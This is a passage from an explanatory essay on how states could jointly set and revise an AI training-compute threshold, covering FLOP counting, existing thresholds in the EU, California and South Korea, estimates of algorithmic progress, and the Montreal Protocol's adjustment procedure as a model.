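# How states could jointly revise a shared AI compute threshold

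## What is a shared compute threshold, and why is changing one a legal problem?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law on artificial intelligence. A developer that uses more than this amount to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The European Union, California and South Korea each have a threshold in force. A shared threshold would be one that several states apply together, so that a developer gains nothing by moving its training to a more lenient country. No treaty in force appears to contain one, although several authors have proposed agreements that would. Better algorithms steadily change what a given amount of computation can produce, so any threshold will need revising. A legislature with enough votes can revise its own threshold, but a shared threshold needs a procedure for changing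 it in every state that has accepted it.

### Counting a training run

Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A threshold refers to the total FLOP over a whole training run. Chip makers advertise a different quantity, the number of steps a chip can perform each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

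To train a language model, a developer runs a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects them along the way. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more when the training software works out the correction. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

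training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's 10^26. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, training the invented model would take roughly 6,300 A100s running for ten weeks. In practice it would take more chips or more time, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

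The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Lawmakers must choose whether to count that later work. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would leave all of this out. They found that fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at different companies, so a regulator would have to keep re-measuring.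 But their percentages describe the methods of 2024, and they also report that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The choice of what to count can decide whether a law applies. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 on Heim and Koessler's count. If fine-tuning adds 14 percent and is included, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reported no agreed standard for the measurement, and the European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to training compute. States that agreed on a number without a counting rule could still disagree about which models it covers.

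### Why regulators use it, and what it triggers

Regulators care about what a model can do, but they can test that only once the model exists. Computation is a useful stand-in because developers can estimate it before training starts, since they have to reserve and pay for the chips. The AI Act relies on this. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, training takes so much planning that providers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of expecting to meet it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports.

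Heim and Koessler also support using computation because it correlates with capability, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They concede that it is a crude proxy, since some models above the threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous. They recommend using the threshold as a first filter to bring a model to a regulator's attention, then using tests of the model itself to decide which precautions it needs. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think she underrates their usefulness as a filter, but they too want regulators to update the number.

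Crossing the threshold can bring demanding obligations for developers. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. South Korea requires a risk-management programme that covers the model's whole life. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the developer must also report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning of it.

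A threshold can also apply to the cloud companies that rent out computing power. The clearest example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the order put reporting duties on cloud companies with very large clusters of chips and made them verify the identity of foreign customers. The cluster rule applied to clusters that had fast networking and could run more than 10^20 operations per second, so it measured the speed of the hardware a company had, regardless of how the company used it. The order's separate threshold for developers, 10^26 operations, measured the total number of operations instead of speed.

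Cloud companies matter because regulators otherwise depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found no independent technical way to check reported training compute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

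### The thresholds in force

The main thresholds on training compute in force in October 2026 are these:

| Law | Amount of training computation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", and the model counts as one with systemic risk |
| EU, Commission guidelines (indicative only) | More than 10^23 FLOP | Suggests that a model which generates language, or images or video from text, is "general-purpose" at all |
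| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The developer of such a foundation model is a "frontier developer" |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32, and Decree, Article 24 | 10^26 FLOP or more | Safety duties, if the model also meets two other conditions |

The EU figure is still 10^25 in the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 51* page. Amendments that took effect that day postponed duties on high-risk systems but left those on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq. The lower figure, 10^23, is the compute developers typically use to train a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. By the rule of thumb above, that implies about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts had looked at eight reference models with 0.6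 to 3.8 billion parameters, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts their training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

California imposes its most demanding duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

According to the law firm Shin & Kim, South Korea's two further conditions are that the model uses state-of-the-art technology and that it is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms the compute figure of 10^26 operations. Eichen gives this as operations "per second", which must be a slip, since he is describing a cumulative total.

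### Three ways for states to hold the same number

California and South Korea both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The figure appeared in Biden's order, and South Korean officials took the American standard into account when they chose theirs. This is the loosest way of sharing a threshold, because neither government has any obligation to the other. If California changed its figure next year, South Korea's would stay the same. The two laws also apply the figure differently. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP falls under California's definition because of its compute alone, while in South Korea it must also meet the two other conditions.

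Governments can coordinate more closely through a non-binding standard. A committee of officials or experts agrees on a number and publishes it, and each state then writes it into its own law. Bank regulators set capital requirements this way. The committee can revise its text at a single meeting because the text has no legal force. However, each state decides whether and when to adopt the revision, and a state that never does breaks no legal obligation.

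A binding treaty removes that freedom. Each party owes it to the others to comply with the threshold, and can complain of a breach if another party ignores it. States would want this assurance if they feared that rivals would secretly train larger models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already binds 27 countries, but they share a legislature and an executive that can revise the number. A worldwide agreement would have neither, so its parties would have to rely on the ordinary law of treaties to change it.

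### Why an ordinary amendment is slow

A state joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, usually through a minister or ambassador, to show that it supports the text and means to consider joining. In most treaties, signing does not yet bind the state to the text's obligations. The state becomes bound by ratifying, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. It then sends a document recording its consent to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and formally notifies the other parties of each step. For many worldwide treaties, the depositary is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Technical details such as lists and numerical limits often sit in an annex, an attachment that is legally part of the treaty but may have an easier amendment procedure.

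Amending a treaty normally means repeating the process of making one. The parties first adopt the new text at a meeting, often by consensus, which lets a single state block the change by formally objecting. Each government then decides whether to ratify the amendment, which enters into force only once a fixed share of the parties, commonly two thirds or three quarters, has accepted it.

A treaty amendment can take years to enter into force. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted new limits on greenhouse-gas emissions for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by 144 parties, three quarters of the total, and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Compute thresholds need to be revised faster. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so it would grow about sixteenfold during a two-year delay.

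Besides being slow, an amendment can leave the parties with different thresholds. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty being amended provides otherwise. Suppose that thirty states share a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and adopt an amendment that halves it, to take effect once twenty have ratified. The new threshold then applies among those twenty, while the old one still applies among the other ten and between the two groups. A developer with a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP now has duties in twenty countries and none in the other ten, and the twenty have no legal ground for complaint. If the parties halve the threshold again before the ten have accepted the first amendment, three thresholds may be in force under one treaty.

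Governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait. A state that ratifies a stricter threshold early burdens its own developers while their competitors elsewhere still operate under the old one.

Negotiators can write a different rule into the treaty. The best-known is tacit acceptance, under which a change to an annex takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Because silence counts as consent, a busy parliament no longer holds up the change. But a state that joins accepts that it may later be bound by a number its parliament never voted on. To limit this, many treaties let a state that objects in time keep the old number, so the parties can again end up with different ones.

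## How far, and in which direction, would the number have to move?

That depends on what states want the threshold to catch. Some will want it to keep catching models at the same level of capability, such as any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach that level, so the threshold has to fall. Others will want it to catch only the largest models of the day, because nobody yet knows what those models can do or because a regulator has the staff to examine only a handful each year. Training runs keep growing, so for this purpose the threshold has to rise.

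### Two rules, worked over two years

Holding capability constant leads to a fixed-capability rule. Write T0 for the starting threshold, t for the number of years since, and g for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability shrinks each year. Then:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

Following the largest models leads to a frontier-tracking rule, in which c is the factor by which the largest training runs grow each year:

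T(t) = T0 × c^t

Starting from the EU's 10^25 FLOP, the two rules give these thresholds:

| Rule | Yearly factor | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-capability | g = 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Fixed-capability | g = 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Fixed-capability | g = 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Fixed-capability | g = 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Frontier-tracking | c = 4.5 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

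Researchers broadly agree on c. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The table uses the midpoint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Over two years, that interval gives a threshold between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26, a little more than a twofold range. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs stop lengthening, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

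The published values of g are much further apart. Raising g from 3 to 60 changes the two-year result by a factor of 400, from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. At the rated speed of an A100 chip, the first amount would take roughly 580 chips ten weeks, which only a well-funded organisation could afford. The second would take about fifteen chips one week, so a threshold that low would cover many university departments. With g at 16 or 60, the EU's threshold for systemic risk would also drop below 10^23 FLOP, the amount the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

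Leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP satisfies neither aim. If g is 6, then after two years a developer can use just under 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 at the start, without taking on any duties. Meanwhile the largest runs have grown about twentyfold, so models well behind the frontier now exceed 10^25 and their developers have to comply.

### Where the efficiency estimates come from

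Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually infer it the way economists infer productivity growth. They measure how much capability has risen, subtract what the extra computation would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods. Any error in the figures for computation or capability therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

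The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a known scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a parameter or token in a later model counts for more than one in an earlier model. The team fitted this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months,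 with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, which most writers round to 3. The interval for g is about 1.8 to 6.3, which agrees with the two- to sixfold gain that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes from a 2024 study.

This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, and its data stop before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. One of the paper's authors concedes in an Epoch AI newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this may be a serious flaw. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, progress could turn out to be much faster or slower, perhaps up to nine times slower.

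A newer estimate dispenses with the loss and uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers' models soon score close to full marks on any one benchmark, which then no longer separates good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They then related each model's place on the scale, C, to its training compute, F:

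C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the team needed groups of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three such groups, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and so:

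g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes g greatly. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a g of 4.5, while a k of 0.12 gives 12. The three LLaMA groups differ about this much. The original LLaMA models point to a fivefold yearly gain, LLaMA 2 to a fourfold one, and LLaMA 3.1 to a twentyfold one. The team distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Including statistical uncertainty, the full range is 1 to 50. A g of 1 would mean no progress, and the threshold could stay where it was. When the team looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

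### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates two meanings of algorithmic progress. One is how much improved methods speed up the most advanced models. The other is catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less computation. A fixed-capability rule should use the catch-up rate, because it concerns capabilities that some developer has already reached.

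The full post takes several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, it lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median across levels is a sixteenfold efficiency gain each year, and the weighted average is 57, which the post rounds to 60. Individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000, and one commenter on the post distrusted the method because of this spread. The same commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. The author reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the commenter withdrew that point.

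Other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also often use far more computation when answering, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. But the two sides ended up with similar estimates. When asked how much less computation it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, the author predicted a twentyfold reduction. The commenter predicted about thirteenfold, but warned that this measure would overstate true catch-up. Both thought a g of 3 was too low. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

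The other recent figures fall mostly between these. Epoch AI's essay, which includes refinements after pre-training, estimates about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and warns that the evidence is poor. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 and concludes that thresholds must come down as efficiency improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a lower figure, from a study of what users pay to run openly available models at a fixed score on a science benchmark. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year. This is weak evidence against the higher figures, though, because it concerns running models rather than training them.

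### Why g may not be a constant

Part of the disagreement may arise because g depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which all leading language models now use, and they later found a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. According to Epoch AI, the transformer in the paper's experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the trend a long way, to 10^23.

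If the paper is right, T0 / g^t with a single g measured on large models will lower the threshold too far, because methods have improved less at the smaller scales it reaches as it falls. The two rules would also be linked. If the largest runs grew more slowly, measured efficiency gains would slow too, and states would have to revise both rates.

The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which computation is counted. Epoch AI suggests that better data, much of it written by other AI models, explains more of the progress than better algorithms do. Researchers record a big gain when they count only the computation of the model they are measuring and not that of the larger model that produced its data. A regulator that counts the computation for synthetic data, as the EU does, will find a lower g than one that does not, so states would have to agree on what to count before they could agree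 on how fast to lower the threshold.

### What companies keep to themselves

Better statistics would have limited value, because the most useful data are private. Few leading developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has had to estimate it for some models from their benchmark scores. A regulator can use such an estimate to judge roughly which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, but not to measure efficiency, because the estimate already assumes a relation between computation and capability. MIRI's analysis leaves out many proprietary models because good figures aren't available. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation, and including it could have made that part of the trend less steep.

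Outsiders know even less about the work that follows pre-training. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only company with a reasoning model to have shared details of its methods and how it divided its computation. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate a trend for this stage. It lists only one company figure, Anthropic's threefold a year, which Anthropic calls informal and does not explain. Companies also generally do not disclose whether they trained a model on the output of a larger one.

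Developers could narrow the range themselves, since they test new methods on models of several sizes before a large training run. A regulator could pay for similar experiments, and Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU's enforcement authority should do so. They also warn that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive.

Secrecy also affects the frontier-tracking rule, though less severely. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A rival may have used more compute to train a model without disclosing the amount.

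### The case for following the frontier

Erben, Negele and colleagues considered both aims for the EU and chose to follow the frontier. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make a fixed level of capability increasingly hard to track. They also argue that a capability can become less dangerous over time as society builds defences against it, which is a reason to let the threshold rise. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. Lennart Heim, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds with Koessler.

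Their main concern is the regulator's workload. They forecast that the number of models exceeding 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 would be 25 at the low end and hundreds under aggressive assumptions, and they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A lower threshold would cover many more models. For levels far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models.

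The study describes two developments that would defeat a frontier-tracking threshold. First, developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with refinements that use little compute, so capability would rise while compute barely increased. The study found no sign of this. Second, algorithmic efficiency might improve faster than training runs grow. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold and find some way to keep it from covering old models.

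Erben and colleagues assumed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but acknowledged that the measurements were uncertain. With c between 4 and 5, the assumption holds if g is 3 but fails if g is 6, and fails by a much wider margin at MIRI's estimates of 16 or 60. Both of MIRI's estimates appeared in December 2025, two months after the study. If they are even roughly right, the second danger may already have arrived, and a regulator that follows only the largest models will miss models trained with less compute that match the frontier's capabilities from a year earlier.

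The study compares three procedures for changing the number. First, a regulator could tie the threshold to the largest known training run and set it, for example, at a tenth of that, which gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP with Grok 4 as the reference. This needs no meeting, but it doesn't account for efficiency, makes planning harder for developers, and gives a leading company some influence over the threshold through what it discloses. Second, the regulator could review the number at fixed intervals after consulting industry and experts. Developers would know when to expect a change, but they could also time their training runs around it. If reviews took place every six months, the threshold would have to allow for the largest runs doubling in between. Third, a permanent expert body could follow developments and adjust the number when it sees a need. This requires more staff, and a developer might face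 new duties for its model at short notice.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the permanent body, because it would build up expertise and could react to a sudden breakthrough. In their executive summary, they put more weight on reviews twice a year, with the option of calling another in between. Either would be fairly easy to arrange inside the EU, where the Commission already has officials for the task. Among sovereign states, the permanent body would let experts change a legal duty without a vote by the governments bound by it, which many governments would resist.

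### Is training compute still a good enough guide?

Both rules are useful only while training compute roughly tracks capability, and critics argue that the link is weakening. One reason is that a growing share of the work happens after pre-training. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model at this stage, mostly to improve reasoning. They also cite a small model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that took about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Such gains have limits, since small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects.

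Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, is a harder problem. A user can have a model reason for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. On hard reasoning tasks, this extra computation is roughly interchangeable with training compute, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples many answers. The paper found no existing regime that attaches a duty to inference. Revising a training threshold could not fully make up for this, because the developer trains the model once, while each user decides afterwards how much more computation to use. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold to allow for heavy use would also cover models that people use only lightly.

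Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation copies an existing capability, so someone must first train the large model, and a threshold that tracks the frontier would catch that model. The copies could escape the threshold, including those that a developer in another country makes later.

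Heim and Koessler's defence of the threshold as a first filter still holds for harmless models that exceed it, since later tests can clear them at modest cost. The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator that relies on the filter never tests them. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models, but note that the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. A shared threshold would need a similar power alongside it. Without one, states that care about dangerous capabilities would have to set the number lower than their regulators could comfortably handle, and keep lowering it.

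## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits without ratification?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states limit, and in most cases phase out, the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits through a procedure called adjustment. They agree on new limits at one of their annual meetings, and some months later these bind every party, including any that opposed them. The changes don't need ratification, and a government can't opt out of them without leaving the treaty. The parties have mostly used adjustments to phase out chemicals sooner, so the procedure is a natural model for a compute threshold that has to keep falling.

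### The procedure, step by step

The rules are in Article 2, paragraph 9. According to the current text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, an adjustment goes through six steps. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, and the Secretariat is the treaty's permanent office.)

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and the costs, under Article 6. Any adjustment has to rest on these assessments.
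2. The Secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.
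5. The depositary, who is the Secretary-General of the United Nations, notifies every party of the decision.
6. Six months after that notice, the decision takes effect for all parties, unless the decision itself sets another date.

Three panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of losing it, and technology and economics. They publish full assessments every four years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) reports that the environmental effects panel drew on 43 scientists from 18 countries for its 2018 assessment. The panels cannot change a limit. Governments decide whether to act on an assessment, and they have no formula for setting the new limit. For the EU, Erben and colleagues favoured a stronger arrangement, in which a permanent expert body would adjust the compute threshold itself.

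Parties can adjust the limits on production and consumption and the dates they take effect, the values for how much each chemical damages the ozone layer, and, since 2019, similar values for climate warming. Paragraph 11 also lets any party adopt stricter limits than the shared ones.

Steps two and six alone take a year. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the parties adopted the latest adjustment on 9 November 2018, the depositary sent the notice on 21 December, and the adjustment took effect on 21 June 2019. Including the advance circulation, the process took at least thirteen months from proposal to binding law. Over thirteen months, a compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall by a factor of 3.3 if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and by a factor of 20 if it improved sixteenfold.

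The delay does less harm in the ozone treaty because each adjustment usually sets a series of limits for many years ahead. The parties can plan this way because they choose how quickly to give up a chemical. States that wanted to keep a compute threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would have to follow the progress of algorithms, which they cannot schedule.

### Who can outvote whom

The original 1987 version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* required the two thirds voting in favour to also represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties replaced this condition with the two separate majorities described in step four.

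Suppose the treaty has 60 parties and all of them vote. Forty are developed countries that account for 90 percent of consumption, and twenty are developing countries. Under the 1987 rule, the forty could impose a stricter limit even if all twenty developing countries opposed it, because they had the required two thirds of the votes and more than half of consumption. Under the London rule, they would also need at least eleven of the twenty to agree.

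The London rule also ended the largest users' power to block adjustments on their own. If the five largest users in the example accounted for 55 percent of consumption, they could block any adjustment under the 1987 rule, even if the other 55 parties supported it. Under the London rule they have five votes out of sixty, and would need many of the other developed countries to join them to block a change.

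Developing countries had good reason to object to the old rule, which weighted votes by consumption. To qualify for the treaty's special terms, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person each year, so the rule gave the least influence to the countries with the most room to grow. But the treaty needed their participation, because a chemical released anywhere damages the same ozone layer. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out a package that introduced the separate majorities, let developing countries comply ten years later than the others, and created a fund to cover their costs. The separate majorities also give developed countries some protection, since developing countries cannot impose a limit on them by numbers alone.

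States sharing a compute threshold would face a similar choice. Votes weighted by computing power would give the United States and probably China a veto, while one vote per state would let countries with no large AI developers outvote them. Requiring separate majorities from different groups of states would avoid both outcomes, if negotiators could agree on which states belong in each group.

### What still needs ratification

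Parties can adjust only what is already in the treaty. To add a chemical, they need an ordinary amendment. The 1987 text was less clear. One sentence made a decision to add a chemical effective once two thirds of those voting had accepted it, although the same paragraph referred to the ordinary amendment procedure. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. Governments let a meeting change the limits on chemicals already listed, but kept the decision to accept limits on a new one.

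Amendments to the Montreal Protocol have taken much longer to take effect than adjustments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five amendments, from 1990 to 2016. The adjustments adopted in June 1990 took effect in about eight months, while the London Amendment, adopted at the same meeting, took more than two years, until 10 August 1992. The adjustments of November 1992 also took less than a year, and bound every party from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The Beijing Amendment took almost 27 months, from 3 December 1999 to 25 February 2002, as ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1999) records. By 2018 all 197 parties had ratified the first four amendments, so those amendments did eventually bind every party.

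The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in October 2016, extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted these to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants the treaty first targeted. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. When the 2018 meeting closed, 60 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, less than a third of the total. It entered into force on 1 January 2019.

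The Kigali Amendment sets its limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For one group of countries, for example, the production limit falls from 95 percent of a baseline in 2020–2024 to 15 percent from 2036, according to the text published by the UK government (2024). To convert tonnes of an HFC into this unit, regulators multiply by its global warming potential, a value listed in the treaty. Kigali also allowed parties to adjust these values, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. States had to ratify the decision to control HFCs, but they can now change both the schedule and the conversion values without further ratification.

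A compute treaty could make the same distinction between adjustments and changes that need ratification. Moving the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to another figure would be an adjustment. Extending the duties to inference compute, which a training threshold does not cover, would be closer to adding a chemical to the Protocol, and governments would probably insist on ratifying it.

### What the parties have changed

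The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. Dates in the table are for developed countries unless otherwise noted. Halons are firefighting chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are less damaging replacements for CFCs, and methyl bromide is a pesticide.

| Meeting | Main changes | From adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs: from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000. Halons: from a freeze to a phase-out by 2000 | 8 months |
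| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out of CFCs moves from 2000 to 1996, and of halons from 2000 to 1994 | 10 months |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: from a freeze to a phase-out by 2010, and its ozone value from 0.7 to 0.6. HCFCs: first dates for developing countries | 8 months (13 for the ozone value) |
| Montreal, 1997 | Phase-out of methyl bromide moves from 2010 to 2005 | Almost 9 months |
| Beijing, 1999 | End dates for the production still allowed to supply developing countries: 2010 for CFCs and halons, 2015 for methyl bromide | Over 6 months, by the default rule |
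| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: phase-out in developing countries moves from 2040 to 2030, and the 2010 limit in developed countries from 35 to 25 percent | Over 6 months, by the default rule |
| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs: new permitted uses after the phase-out | 7 months |

The early changes were large. Under the original treaty, a hypothetical developed country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could still have used 80,000 tonnes in 1996. The 1990 schedule, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cut this to 50,000. The later text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) shows that the 1992 adjustment lowered the 1996 limit to zero, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. A parliament that ratified the treaty in 1988 had accepted a 50 percent cut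 by the end of the 1990s. Five years later, its country had a duty to stop using CFCs by 1996, although the parliament had never voted on the change.

The original text also made tightening the default. The 50 percent cut was to apply automatically from July 1998, and states that wanted to keep the looser limit could stop it only with two thirds of the votes, cast by parties that together accounted for two thirds of consumption. Negotiators could do the same with a compute threshold by scheduling reductions in advance and requiring a large majority to cancel one.

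The parties have used adjustments less since 1999. The next two came in 2007 and 2018. By then the parties had already set end dates for most of the chemicals they controlled, so the slowdown need not mean that the procedure had stopped working.

### Methyl bromide: a worked case

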